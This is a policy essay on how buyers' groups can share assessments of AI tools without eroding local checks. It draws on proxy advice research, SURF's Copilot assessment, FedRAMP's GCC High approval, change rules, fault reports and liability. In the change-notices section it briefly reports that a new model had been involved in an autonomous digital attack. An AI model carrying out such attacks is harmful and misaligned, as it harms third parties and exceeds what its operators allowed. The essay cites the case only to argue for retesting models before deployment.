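A clinic that checks a tool and reports its findings does the work, but the other clinics get most of the benefit. In Buechel and colleagues' example with 21 shareholders, research is worthwhile for the group if it costs each shareholder less than 1.25% of what the right decision is worth to the company. But a shareholder will do it voluntarily only if it costs less than 0.0084%, about 150 times less. A buyers' group that wants its members' findings will have to make reporting a condition of membership or pay for it.

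The models are also too optimistic when applied to AI. Shareholders see the proposals their adviser opposes because they have to vote on them, but a clinic that shops from an approved list sees only the tools on which vendor and assessor agree. The list omits refused tools, for which the clinic's own check would be most useful, so the clinic never sees the disagreement that prompts research in Buechel and colleagues' model. This is another reason to publish refusals, along with any doubts the assessor has about an approved vendor's claims.

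Shareholders in the same company all want the same question answered, but each AI buyer also has to know whether the tool suits its own site. The 90% in the example is only the chance that the tool is sound in general. A silent run can be worth doing just to check whether the tool suits the site, even when no result could overturn the verdict on the tool itself.

### What investors do with voting advice

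Evidence from real shareholders suggests that many follow advice automatically, though it is hard to tell how many would otherwise have done research. In *The proxy advisory industry*, Shu worked out which adviser each mutual fund used from the format of its official filings, then compared funds' votes on the same proposals. When ISS recommended voting against a director, its customers were 20 percentage points more likely to do so than other investors. For Glass Lewis, the gap was 13 points. Some of the difference may arise because investors choose advisers whose views they already share.

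Funds that bought advice from both firms provide a better test of convenience. Those that voted through ISS's software agreed with ISS 13 points more often, and those that voted through Glass Lewis's software agreed with Glass Lewis 19 points more often. These funds had both recommendations, so the likely explanation is that people tend to accept whatever their software has already filled in. Other explanations are possible because the funds chose their software. Procurement software that marks approved AI tools as "cleared" by default could have a similar effect.

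Shu (2020), in *Proxy Advice Industry and Its Growing Influence*, a paper that accompanied a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reported that the share of the proxy adviser ISS's customers who followed its advice blindly rose from 12% in 2006 to 23% in 2017. Blind following is more common among smaller investors, who have the least money for research. Matsusaka and Shu (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) concluded that proxy advice had caused funds to vote against their "informed preferences" on some issues. They suspected that the advisers were responding to pressure from activists, but could not be certain.

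However, agreement with an adviser is a poor measure of how carefully an investor has considered a vote. Hu, Malenko and Zytnick (2026), in *Custom Proxy Voting Advice*, used Glass Lewis data, including the timing of votes, to infer which ballots funds had submitted by hand and which the software had sent automatically. About 80% of funds received custom advice, based on their own voting policies, instead of Glass Lewis's standard advice.

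Among funds with only the standard advice, 95.4% of automatic ballots matched it, compared with 74.5% of those submitted by hand. Among funds with custom advice, only 74.5% of automatic ballots matched the standard advice. A fund can therefore depart from the standard advice on about a quarter of its ballots without anyone looking at the proposals, because its staff made their judgments earlier, when they wrote the policy.

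Hu and colleagues also found some support for the idea that disagreement prompts research. Funds were about six percentage points more likely to vote by hand when Glass Lewis opposed a company's management on at least one proposal, and about three points more likely when ISS did. For special meetings, which often concern a merger or another major decision, the increase was more than 13 points. Manual voting also jumped when a company had its first contentious meeting, and it showed no sign of rising beforehand.

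At contentious meetings, funds with custom advice increased their manual voting more than funds without it, which fits the idea that a good policy for routine matters frees people to look at the difficult ones. But funds that chose a ready-made policy from Glass Lewis's menu, about 1.4% of the total, rarely voted by hand on more than 5–7% of ballots, even at these meetings. They also held shares in about twice as many companies as other funds. Hu and colleagues don't claim that custom advice caused any of this, since funds that care more about voting are also more likely to pay for it.

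### Rules against mechanical reliance

Rules about relying on a shared verdict have a longer history in credit ratings. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay, and before the 2008 financial crisis many regulations used these grades to decide what banks, insurers and funds could hold. In the crisis, investors lost heavily on mortgage-backed securities with top grades. Buechel and colleagues cite an argument by Sangiorgi and Spatt (2017) that rating agencies, like proxy advisers, can crowd out investors' own research. Regulations gave investors another reason not to look beyond the grade, because they could satisfy their supervisors with a grade they privately doubted.

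The United States tried to remove this reason with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required federal agencies to replace references to credit ratings in their rules with their own standards of creditworthiness. Since 2013, the European Union has instead required financial firms to make their own credit risk assessments and not rely "solely or mechanistically" on ratings. Supervisors may take a firm's size and complexity into account when they check this.

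Both approaches had problems. The standard US capital rules for banks replaced ratings with a cruder measure that gives most corporate loans the same risk weight, whether the borrower is strong or weak. The EU hoped to delete references to ratings from its law by 2020 if it could find an alternative, but its bank capital rules still use them. Private contracts can also still require a certain grade after regulators stop doing so. These changes show how hard it is to write rules without a shared verdict, but not how much more research investors now do.

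International bank standards agreed in 2017 contain a more useful idea for AI. A bank that uses ratings must also do its own due diligence, which raises the capital it must set aside if it finds more risk than the rating implies, but can never lower it. A buyers' group could adopt the same rule, letting a local check restrict or reject an approved tool but not overturn a refusal. This would stop an enthusiastic manager from finding reasons to buy a refused tool. It would also keep out some sound tools, since half of those refused in the first example were sound, but a clinic can usually choose another product.

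The SEC took a similar line on voting advice. Under its 2019 guidance, as Buechel and colleagues summarise it, investment advisers must scrutinise the methods of the proxy advisers they use, and following the advice mechanically is incompatible with their duty to clients. The SEC later considered restricting ballots that software fills in and submits automatically. Hu and colleagues warn that such a ban could backfire, because funds that had to handle every routine proposal by hand would have less time for contentious ones. Some might also go back from custom to standard advice.

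Requiring buyers to be careful can increase their reliance on a shared source. Malenko and Malenko cite a 2003 SEC rule requiring mutual funds to vote in their clients' best interests as one reason demand for proxy advice grew. Similarly, a rule requiring every clinic to document its evaluation of each AI tool could lead clinics to file the assessor's report without adding any evaluation of their own.

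### SURF and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Researchers know much less about AI buyers. The American hospital survey records whether a hospital has evaluated its models, but not whether it did less because someone else had already evaluated them. To measure how much a shared verdict reduces buyers' own checking, researchers would need to compare what similar buyers check with and without one. Such evidence is scarce, and most of what follows comes from one Dutch case.

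SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions, commissioned a central data protection impact assessment (DPIA) of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant in programs such as Word and Outlook that can draw on an organisation's own emails and documents. In May 2024, SURF began coordinating a trial at about 20 institutions. It published the DPIA in December. The 213-page document found four high risks, according to Computable, a Dutch IT magazine. SURF advised against using the product for the time being and offered to withdraw the advice if Microsoft dealt with the risks. The VO Council passed the warning on to secondary school boards in *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024).

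The Dutch central government reached the same conclusion about its own use. SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), a memo from the team that manages the government's large software suppliers, traced the high risks mainly to Microsoft's lack of openness about how it processes personal data. Microsoft had not yet made any concrete commitments, and the team advised that organisations could not yet use the product legally. Manageable trials could continue, for example with enough internal supervision and no tasks aimed at processing personal data. Each organisation had to weigh this for itself.

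The team also started a wider assessment of effects on fundamental rights, but stopped because the method did not suit a general-purpose AI system. Small institutions could not have discovered this cheaply, but any planning the same assessment could learn from the memo that they needed a different method.

By September 2025, Microsoft had taken or announced measures against all four high risks. Privacy Company, the consultancy that did the assessment for SURF, reports two medium risks and nine low ones in *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025). The medium risks were inaccurate personal data in Copilot's answers and Microsoft's practice of keeping usage data for 18 months. SURF now advised restraint. A further reassessment in May 2026 left the advice unchanged and the two medium risks in place, according to Kimmijser's *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, a post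 on Microsoft's own site.

Under the revised verdict, institutions had to decide which tasks staff and students could use Copilot for, write a policy, change settings such as access to the search engine Bing, and monitor the quality of work produced with Copilot. Several of the risks rated low were low only if institutions took these steps. SURF also asked institutions to send it a copy of every complaint about inaccurate personal data. This kind of reporting lets separate buyers learn from one another.

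At Eindhoven University of Technology, the shared assessment gave local staff a list to work from and did not replace them. The university's privacy team had advised against Microsoft 365 Copilot before SURF did, according to *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365's Copilot*, an article in the university's news magazine, Cursor. The team planned to go through the points in the DPIA in January 2025 to decide the terms on which the university's own trial could continue. Until then, the university limited the product to less than 1% of its employees.

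Radboud University seems to have relied on SURF more heavily. In a 2026 notice to staff and students, *Copilot Chat enhanced with access to up-to-date web information*, the university says it does not offer the full product because it is following SURF's advice to be cautious and because licences are expensive. It offers a simpler chatbot that cannot see people's emails and files.

Two universities are too few to show what the sector did, and both declined the tool, which is easier because it requires no usage policy or monitoring. The harder test is whether institutions that bought Copilot carried out the steps that made its risks low.

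SLBdiensten's survey of Dutch secondary schools, *Onderzoek security- en governanceoplossingen en AI* (2026), gives limited evidence on this question. It covers three groups of schools, and the group that already had Copilot mentioned problems with data quality, governance and cost. Across all three groups, the main obstacles to managing security were a lack of time and staff, complicated settings and a poor overview for the board. Schools found assessments inadequate if they didn't set out concrete steps. SLBdiensten, which supplies software licences to schools, gives no percentages and did not ask whether schools had made their own data protection impact assessment (DPIA).

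Readers can also take different messages from the same careful verdict. Radboud saw the remaining risks as a reason to wait, while the heading of Microsoft's post about the reassessment said that deployment in the public sector "remains possible". A school that reads only one of these accounts could decide to deploy or to wait, depending on which one it read, without having looked at the assessment.

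### Forms of verdict that encourage checking

An assessor can't make buyers think, but the form of its verdict affects what they need to think about.

| Form of verdict | Effect on local checking | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved list | Buyers see only the tools that passed, with little reason to look further | Hides doubts and refusals |
| Approval that other bodies must accept | Ends repeat assessments | May also end checks that depend on the site |
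| Advice with conditions, as from SURF | Gives each buyer a list of tasks | Buyers without staff may skip them |
| Verdict fitted to each buyer's stated needs | Buyers do their thinking before the verdict | Ready-made options may attract those who check least |
| Verdict with flags on doubtful points | Directs limited time to where it is most useful | Buyers will ignore flags if every tool has several |

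The NHS innovator passport is an example of the second form. It is meant to stop NHS bodies from insisting on a new assessment of a product that another NHS body has already assessed. The UK government announced it in July 2025, to be introduced over two years. The problem is real, since hospital trusts have refused to accept each other's safety forms for chest X-ray tools. Duplicate checks can use up the time a trust needs for more useful ones.

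A passport should not discourage every later assessment. A second trust has no need to reread the vendor's security audit, but it does need to find out how the product performs on its own scanners and patients. The passport should therefore list the questions that later buyers may not reopen, the product version those answers apply to, and the smaller set of questions that every buyer still has to answer. Otherwise a vendor could use the passport to resist a reasonable request for a local trial.

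In *Other people's votes*, Hu, Malenko and Zytnick propose requiring proxy advisers to attach "attention flags" to recommendations that involve serious trade-offs, high stakes or circumstances particular to one company. Flags can make a weak local check worthwhile. Suppose the assessor in the first example marks 200 of its 1,000 approvals as doubtful, and these include 80 of the 100 unsound tools. Then 97.5% of the other 800 tools are sound, and buyers can accept them without checking. If buyers check only the doubtful tools and reject those that fail, they avoid 56 unsound tools and lose 36 sound ones. Checking all 1,000 and rejecting every failure would avoid 70 unsound tools but lose 270 sound ones, and take five times as many checks.

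The assessor's warnings have to be specific. A clinic that reads "we tested only 12 consultations with an interpreter" knows to check its own interpreted consultations, but it can't tell what to check from "use with care". The assessor also has to publish warnings early. A warning published the week after a school signs a three-year contract can't prompt a useful check, just as late voting advice could not in Buechel and colleagues' model.

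As with custom advice, a buyer could state its requirements before it sees any verdict, such as the languages its patients speak, the record system it uses and the most alerts its staff can handle. The assessor could then apply these requirements to every tool it examines and return a verdict for that buyer. This suits small institutions because they do the work once instead of for each tool. But the requirements have to be their own. If the assessor offers three standard profiles, many buyers will quickly pick one, and the evidence on ready-made voting policies suggests that they won't look much further.

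Assessors should also publish how accurate they are, based on repeat tests and faults found later, so that buyers can judge when a check is worth the trouble. In Malenko and Malenko's model, such disclosure usually helps shareholders, but not always. If an adviser is equally likely to be worthless or right 70% of the time, shareholders who don't know which will treat its advice as right 60% of the time and keep doing their own research. If they learn that it is right 70% of the time, they stop, and the group does worse than it would without an adviser. Clinics that decide separately don't have this problem, although a group that depends on its members' reports might.

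### Signs that checking is eroding

A buyers' group can find out whether its members still check, at little cost, from four measures.

| Measure | How to collect it | Warning sign | Possible innocent reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buyers that open the full report | Download records | The share falls while purchases do not | The summary has improved |
| Buyers that record a local reason | One or two sentences at purchase | Blank or identical answers | The tool is routine |
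| Buyers that depart from the verdict | Approved tools turned down after a check, and refused tools bought | No departures in a year | The verdicts are accurate |
| Buyers that report a fault | Reports per 100 buyers, with the tool's version | No reports, or reports from only a few buyers | The tool works well |

None of these signs that a buyer is checking is reliable alone. A manager can open a report without reading it, and a buyer that departs from the verdict may have done so for a bad reason, such as a discount. Local reasons are harder to fake if the form asks for a fact that only the buyer could know, such as how many of its last 200 cases the tool flagged. The assessor can also look for identical wording in different buyers' forms, as it would in audit reports.

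If 50 clinics ran the 70% check on the same sound tool, about 15 of them would get a bad result by mistake. An assessor that hears of no bad results can therefore infer that clinics aren't running the check or aren't reporting the results, and it should not count their silence as 50 successful tests.

The assessor should also compare flagged tools with unflagged ones. If buyers read the flags, they should open more reports and record more checks for flagged tools, just as investors vote by hand more often when an adviser opposes management. If 30% of buyers open the full report whether or not a tool has a flag, the flags are having no effect. This comparison is better than an overall rate of checking because it allows for buyers who sensibly ignore routine verdicts.

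Small groups should be cautious about interpreting changes from one year to the next. With 40 buyers, a fall from 60% to 45% in the share opening reports could easily be chance, while the same fall among 400 buyers almost certainly is not. It also helps to track small and large buyers separately. Smaller investors are more likely to follow advice automatically, and a high average among AI buyers could hide small clinics that have stopped checking. The group should start counting before the first verdict comes out, because it can't reconstruct a baseline afterwards.

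A large group could go further and run an experiment. Suppose it has 400 members and an approved tool with two known weak points. It could send a random half of its members the verdict first and then the evidence. The other half would get the evidence and a short list of local questions first, and the verdict a week later. If 20% of the first half and 35% of the second half then ran a local check, the difference would almost certainly be due to the order in which they received the material. Hu and colleagues point out that research on voting advice lacks this kind of random variation, which an AI assessor could create by sending two versions of an email.

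## Preparing for a wrong verdict

Even a careful assessor will sometimes approve a bad tool, and every buyer that relied on the verdict will then have it. Suppose a vendor offers a bad tool to 500 buyers. If each buyer checks it independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting it, about 50 will end up with the tool, usually between 37 and 63. If all 500 follow one assessor that wrongly accepts bad tools 4% of the time, the average falls to 20, but each bad tool reaches either all 500 buyers or none.

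| One bad tool, 500 buyers | Each buyer decides alone | All follow one assessor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number who accept it | 50 | 20 |
| Chance that nobody accepts it | Practically zero | 96% |
| Chance that all 500 accept it | Practically zero (0.1 to the power of 500) | 4% |
| Chance that all 500 accept at least one of 20 bad tools | Practically zero | 56% |

The assessor has a lower average error than the separate buyers but, unlike them, is exposed to correlated failure. The last row shows that even an assessor this good will more likely than not let a bad tool through to everyone by the time it has assessed 20, so it makes sense to plan for a wrong verdict from the start.

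A shared mistake is harder to notice. If 50 of 500 buyers choose a bad tool and the other 450 turn it down, somebody may ask the 50 why. If all 500 buy it, nobody's choice looks odd. But a shared mistake is easier to correct, because one notice can reach everyone. If the 50 separate buyers each take a year to discover their mistake, they use the bad tool for a total of 600 buyer-months. If an assessor wrongly approves the tool for all 500 buyers but withdraws it within a month, they use it for at most 500 buyer-months. Cutting the assessor's error rate from 4% to 3% reduces the average exposure by a quarter, while cutting the time to withdrawal from a year to a month reduces it by 92%.

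### Buyers who choose alone also fail together

The comparison treats the 500 separate buyers as independent, but they aren't, because they read the same sales material. Suppose one bad tool in ten has a brochure so persuasive that 82% of buyers accept the tool, while only 2% accept each of the others. The average is still 10%, or 50 buyers per bad tool, but in one case in ten about 410 buyers accept the same bad tool. On these invented figures, the assessor does better on average, and mass failures are also less common with the assessor, occurring for 4% of bad tools instead of 10%.

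Real buyers probably fall between the two extremes. Most American hospitals with predictive AI use models from their health records vendor, and schools often rely on data from the vendors of the tools they buy. But the objection strengthens the case for pooling only if the assessor looks beyond the vendor's claims. An assessor that accepts those claims repeats the vendor's errors to everyone and adds its own authority to them.

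Local checks reduce the danger even if few buyers run them, as long as those buyers report what they find to the assessor.

### How FedRAMP came to approve GCC High

The fullest account of a shared verdict going wrong comes from outside AI, in the US government's vetting of cloud services. Agencies used to vet each service separately and sometimes interpreted the same security rules differently. After adopting a policy in 2011 that agencies should favour the cloud, the government set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) to vet services centrally, on the principle of "do once, use many times". The vendor hires and pays an outside firm to assess its product, the same arrangement that produced so many false readings in Gujarat. FedRAMP reviews the file, and agencies can then skip the repeat reviews.

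FedRAMP's small team could not keep up, so many agencies reviewed products themselves against FedRAMP's standards and sent it the results for a final decision. Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of its office software for sensitive government data, reached FedRAMP this way. ProPublica reported the story in March 2026, drawing on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former officials and contractors.

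The Justice Department approved GCC High in early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department. FedRAMP began its own review that April. The reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moves between servers and how Microsoft encrypts it in transit. Microsoft said this was too hard to do for every service, so the reviewers asked for diagrams of the email service alone. Months later Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that didn't show where data is encrypted and decrypted. Members of the review team said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied such detail. According to a former reviewer, two firms that Microsoft had hired as assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, told FedRAMP privately that they could not get the full picture either.

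By October 2023 FedRAMP had spent 480 hours and 18 technical sessions on the review and still did not have the diagrams. Its interim director ended the review and told Microsoft to start again if it still wanted approval. At a meeting with FedRAMP two months later, Microsoft's representative argued that the programme should accept the work that the Justice Department and the assessor had done. The department's chief information officer backed Microsoft. The department had already deployed the product and could not easily give it up.

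Meanwhile GCC High had spread to other agencies and to defence contractors such as Boeing. In 2024 a new FedRAMP director, Pete Waterman, gave the review to a new team, which set aside the argument about diagrams and looked at other evidence. The team reviewed two of the product's many services and found problems it called fundamental, including in how promptly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities. It reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". It then recommended approval, partly because refusing would affect agencies that already used the product. FedRAMP approved GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions. A cover report listed the deficiencies, noted that the product carried unknown risks, and urged agencies to review the file carefully and put their questions to Microsoft.

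Microsoft says it supplied comprehensive documentation, has met the conditions and never received the 2024 findings. John Bergin, who represented the company, blamed the lack of a diagram standard, which he said meant that "there was always something missing". Kratos stands by its assessment and denies that it would ever sign off on a product it could not fully vet. The General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that houses FedRAMP, did not answer questions about GCC High, but said that the programme has stronger oversight than in 2020 and that vendor-paid assessment creates no inherent conflict for auditors who behave professionally.

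Some of the account rests on anonymous sources, and ProPublica describes no breach of GCC High itself, so the product may be safer than the reviewers feared. But the written findings leave little doubt that FedRAMP approved a product whose security it could not judge. Its warning of "unknown risks" was also too vague to tell agencies what to look for. In 2025 the Justice Department learned from an earlier ProPublica article, not from FedRAMP, that Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain the department's systems, although the department allowed only US citizens to do such work without a waiver. Microsoft says that it had told officials about the practice before 2020 and has now ended it, but its written security plan did not mention foreign engineers.

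The GSA now says that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. Agencies often lack the staff to do so, as ProPublica points out, which is much of the reason for having a central programme. The rules for agencies that FedRAMP (2026) published in June also limit what they can demand from vendors. An agency may ask a vendor to clarify its file, but may not require extra material unless a senior official finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP, because the law presumes that a FedRAMP certificate is adequate.

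### How FedRAMP handles AI services now

FedRAMP has prioritized conversational AI since August 2025. To qualify, a service must keep customers' data separate, have demand from at least five major agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers, and be able to meet the security requirements within two months (FedRAMP, 2025). ChatGPT Enterprise was the first on the list. None of the conditions concerns the accuracy of a service's answers, so a certificate is not evidence that a chatbot gives good advice on tax or benefits.

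Quick decisions could prevent a repeat of GCC High by leaving less time for a product to spread before the verdict, but some products have already spread on pilot certificates. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported that the AI search company Perplexity was the first to earn a certificate at the most common level under the full new rules. ChatGPT and about a dozen other products hold pilot certificates at that level. FedRAMP said that products with pilot certificates were already widely used across government, but that it lacked the data to show this properly on its public list. If one of them turns out badly, refusing it a full certificate will be as awkward as refusing GCC High would have been.

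The new process also replaces much of the written description of a product's security with measurements, which should leave less room for a three-year argument about diagrams. It is unclear whether FedRAMP has enough people to check them. Its annual budget fell from $22 million to $11 million in the 2025 fiscal year, with $10 million allocated for 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025). Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of 'top-tier' services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025) reported that headcount had fallen from 80 to 28, and that Waterman was not sure of reaching the target of 43. FedRAMP has since boasted of record numbers of approvals. Better methods may explain some of that, but people who have worked there told ProPublica that the programme has become little more than a rubber stamp.

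### Avoiding the same trap

By 2024 FedRAMP's reviewers knew that the evidence for GCC High was poor, but they approved it anyway because it had become harder to refuse with every agency that adopted it. Suppose a tool will do $20,000 of harm to each buyer that uses it, an equally useful rival does none, and switching to the rival costs $50,000. Before anyone has bought the tool, the assessor can refuse it at no cost. Once 500 buyers have it, refusal costs them $25 million in switching and approval costs them $10 million in harm, so approval looks sensible on the same evidence. A vendor that understands this has an incentive to sell the tool widely before sending the assessor its documents.

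If only some buyers have the tool, an assessor can close it to new buyers and let existing users stay. With 100 users, this would cost $2 million, while approving the tool for everyone would eventually cost $10 million in harm and forcing the 100 to leave would cost $5 million. FedRAMP instead gave GCC High a certificate that every agency could use.

The better remedy is to prevent wide use before the verdict. A buyers' group could let five volunteers try a tool for at most six months while the assessor works, on contracts that end if the assessor rejects the tool. Members will accept this only if the assessor is reasonably quick. Agencies turned to their own reviews because FedRAMP was slow, and a decision on GCC High took more than four and a half years.

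The assessor also needs the power to refuse approval and a rule for when it must do so. The group can publish a list of required documents, a completed sample of each, and a deadline after which any missing document means refusal. With the samples, vendors could not claim that they didn't know what the assessor wanted. FedRAMP's reviewers gave Microsoft a template, but only during the review. Members that already use the tool can give evidence but should not vote on it, and neither should anyone who hopes to work for the vendor. Microsoft hired the Justice Department's former chief information officer in 2025. The company says that this had no connection with GCC High, but a waiting period of a year or two before such a hire would prevent such questions.

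Funding has to keep up with the number of tools. An assessor with 1,600 hours a year can examine four tools at 400 hours each. If members submit ten a year, 18 will be waiting after three years. Those 18 are four and a half years of work, and members will already have bought most of them. The group should set the budget per tool or say openly which tools it will not assess. Money alone will not be enough, since FedRAMP's first review of GCC High took 480 hours, more than this example allows for a whole assessment, and never got past email.

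A second opinion is worth paying for on high-stakes tools, such as software that suggests drug doses. Two assessors that each accept a bad tool 4% of the time, with independent errors, will both accept it only 0.16% of the time. But if half of each one's errors come from the same misleading vendor file, both will accept it about 2% of the time, so the second assessor should work from different evidence. Requiring both to approve also rejects more sound tools. If each wrongly refuses 10% of them independently, together they refuse 19%, which is too many for software that books meeting rooms. GCC High received several opinions, and the second FedRAMP team reached much the same view as the first by another route, but the programme didn't act on it.

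### Changes that reopen a verdict

Vendors change AI tools constantly, so the assessor has to decide which changes should make it reconsider its verdict. FedRAMP used to make vendors request permission for significant changes, but now has them send notices instead, under rules set out in its *Significant Change Notification* (2026). Those rules suit data security better than they suit the quality of an AI tool's work.

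| Change | FedRAMP's rule | A rule for an AI tool that clinics or schools share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine fixes | No notice | No notice, but the vendor keeps a dated record |
| New model in an approved AI service, with no new service seeing customers' data | Notice within 10 business days after the change | Notice 30 business days before, and a short retest before buyers get the model |
| New AI feature that uses customers' data differently | Notice 30 business days before, again 10 before, and again afterwards | The same, with the feature switched off until the assessor has examined it |
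| Emergency change | Notice afterwards | Notice the same day, and a short retest afterwards |

*OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) shows why the second row matters. Kelley reported that agencies had gained access to the new GPT-5.6 models through ChatGPT Enterprise, which FedRAMP had already approved. One of the models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack weeks earlier. Under the rules in the table, a vendor can normally add a model like this and tell agencies up to two weeks later. FedRAMP (2026) defends the notices, arguing that vendors must still manage changes strictly and communicate carefully, and that agencies need new capabilities without undue delay.

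The rule is reasonable for security, since a new model on the same servers may not change who can see the data. But a new model in an AI scribe changes every note the scribe writes. A practice with 1,000 consultations a month could have about 500 notes from the new model in its records before it hears about the change.

For the retest, the assessor can repeat just the 30-recording first round of the shared test, which takes ten hours to score. This round has about a 96% chance of catching a scribe whose error rate has jumped to 20%, but only about a one-in-five chance of catching one whose rate has slipped from 2% to 5%, so the full test is still needed once a year.

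### Fault reports

The assessor has to rely on reports from buyers to find errors that the tests miss. Suppose an AI scribe invents an allergy in one note out of 5,000. A practice with 1,000 consultations a month will see this once every five months, correct the note and move on. Across 500 practices it happens 100 times a month. Even if doctors report only one case in 20, the assessor will receive about five reports in the first month, enough to spot a pattern that no practice could see alone.

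Buyers' reports can reveal a wrong verdict only if they go to one place. Buyers tend to complain to the vendor, which may fix the fault quietly or tell each one that nobody else has the problem. FedRAMP requires agencies to report to it any concern that would probably lead them to withdraw their own approval, and only advises them to tell the vendor too. A buyers' group should also collect less serious reports, since most practices would not give up an AI scribe for recording an allergy the patient doesn't have. The form should only need to ask which version was used, what the tool did, and what it should have done. It should not ask for patients' names. The assessor then publishes the number of reports for each tool, with the vendor's reply.

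Assessors and their staff should use the same channel. FedRAMP had encouraged assessment firms to share privately what they would not write in their official reports. This brought out doubts about GCC High but kept them from the agencies buying the product. The GSA says the correct process is to record such problems as formal findings.

Vendors should report too. *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says that every quarter a vendor must now report changes, vulnerabilities it has decided to accept, incidents or a statement that none occurred, and every agency that uses the service directly. A clinic scheme could ask for much the same, and the list of direct users would be the most useful part.

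### Expiry and withdrawal

An approval without an end date stays in force until somebody finds the time and courage to cancel it. If it has an end date, the vendor has to act to keep it. FedRAMP advises agencies to use a service with only its entry-level certificate for no more than 12 months, unless the vendor is seeking a higher one. It has also published a timetable for retiring its older kind of certificate. It will accept no new ones after 11 June 2027, and existing ones will last until at least the end of 2028. For an AI scribe, a year is a sensible term. The group should stagger the end dates so that the assessor does not face 20 renewals in the same month, and buyers should not sign contracts that outlast the approval unless they have a right to leave.

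When the assessor has to withdraw an approval early, the notice has to reach people who will act on it. In 2025, FedRAMP's messages to vendors about an emergency directive from the US cybersecurity agency "systematically failed" to arrive because inboxes and ticketing systems were badly kept (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP now requires vendors to keep a working address for such messages and tests them with drills. The deadlines for answering an emergency message range from 12 hours for services at the highest level to the fifth business day for those at the lowest (FedRAMP, 2026). Vendors that miss them face penalties from a bad rating on the public list to suspension, and FedRAMP may publish how long each vendor took to respond.

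These drills test vendors, whereas FedRAMP only advises agencies to keep a shared inbox. A scheme for small clinics needs to drill the buyers, because a clinic's listed contact may have left two years ago. Suppose an email reaches 85% of 500 buyers, leaving 75 still using the tool. If phone calls reach 80% of those, 15 are left, and a message that the vendor has to display in the software should reach most of them. The contract with the vendor has to require that message in advance, because a vendor in a dispute with the assessor will not volunteer it.

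The notice should list the tool, the affected versions, what buyers should stop doing and by when, and what to do about work the tool has already done. Practices would need to know, for instance, whether to check the allergies in every note since March or only in those of patients who used an interpreter. If a fault doesn't justify stopping use of the tool entirely, the assessor can restrict it, for example by limiting a scribe to consultations without an interpreter while the vendor works on the problem. According to FedRAMP's change log (2026), the programme's public list has shown since July 2026 which products are in remediation and the history of each certificate. The same update removed the public figures on how many agencies reuse each approval, so outsiders can no longer see how many agencies a withdrawal would affect.

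### A fallback for buyers who must stop

Withdrawing a tool from 500 practices is realistic only if they can manage without it, so each practice should keep its old way of working usable. With an AI scribe, that means doctors can still write their own notes, templates still open, and the practice perhaps works without the scribe for half a day twice a year to find out what has stopped working. Each practice should also check that it can get its recordings and drafts out of the vendor's system after the contract ends.

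Moving to another product takes longer than most buyers expect, because they all want to move at once. If the remaining vendors can set up 20 practices a week, the last of the 500 will wait 25 weeks. If the group had split its members evenly between two approved scribes, the withdrawal of one would affect 250 members, and the last would wait about half as long. Splitting the group does not reduce the average number of buyers with a bad tool, and they may lose a volume discount, but they are much less likely to all have to stop on the same day.

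The two scribes need to run on different models, because many vendors rent their model from the same few companies, and two products built on the same model can go wrong in the same week. Since November, FedRAMP's public list has shown which outside services each product depends on. A buyers' group should ask its vendors for the same information before it chooses the spare scribe.

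## Settling who is liable when an approved tool does harm

Withdrawing a tool prevents further harm, but a patient it has already injured will want compensation. Suppose a doctor in a two-doctor practice prescribes hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, for itching. The practice's AI scribe, which the assessor approved, writes "hydralazine", a drug that lowers blood pressure. The doctor signs the note without reading it. A month later the other doctor renews the prescription from the note, and the patient faints and breaks a hip. She could sue four parties.

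| Defendant | What the patient must show | What the approval changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician | That signing the note unread was careless and led to the injury | Very little |
| Buyer | That it chose or ran the scribe carelessly, or that it answers for its doctor | Helps if the buyer met the conditions, hurts if it ignored them |
| Vendor | In the EU, that the scribe was defective and caused the injury. Elsewhere, usually carelessness | Some evidence of a sound product, but the assessor's test results may show the defect |
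| Assessor | That it owed her a duty of care and that its careless work contributed to the injury | The approval is what she is suing over |

Who is liable varies by country, and courts have decided few cases about AI tools. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* calls liability for AI in the health service "complex and largely uncharted".

### The clinician

English courts have judged doctors by the *Bolam* test since 1957. A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way. Since *Bolitho* in 1997, however, a court can reject a common practice that has no logical basis. The approval is some evidence that responsible doctors would use this scribe, but not that they would sign its notes unread. In its July 2026 letter, NHS England told health service leaders that users remain responsible for reviewing and approving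 what a scribe produces before anyone relies on it. If the software logged that the note was open for only five seconds, the doctor has almost no defence.

A doctor who reads every note has a better defence, especially if the error was an omission. A court might accept that a careful doctor would also have failed to notice that an allergy was missing from the note. The patient would then have no claim against the doctor and would have to pursue the other parties.

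### Whether a recognised list protects the buyer

A practice is normally liable for the mistakes of the doctors it employs. English law also gives some institutions a *non-delegable duty*, which makes them responsible for work being done carefully even if they hire someone else to do it. According to NHS England, liability may fall on the hospital trust or practice by default if nobody can establish who else is liable, or if the supplier has too little insurance. The trust or practice can sue the supplier afterwards.

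This rule largely resolves the worry that nobody is responsible, at least for the patient, who can sue an institution even when the practice, the vendor and the assessor all blame one another. The practice, rather than the patient, bears the cost of sorting out the blame.

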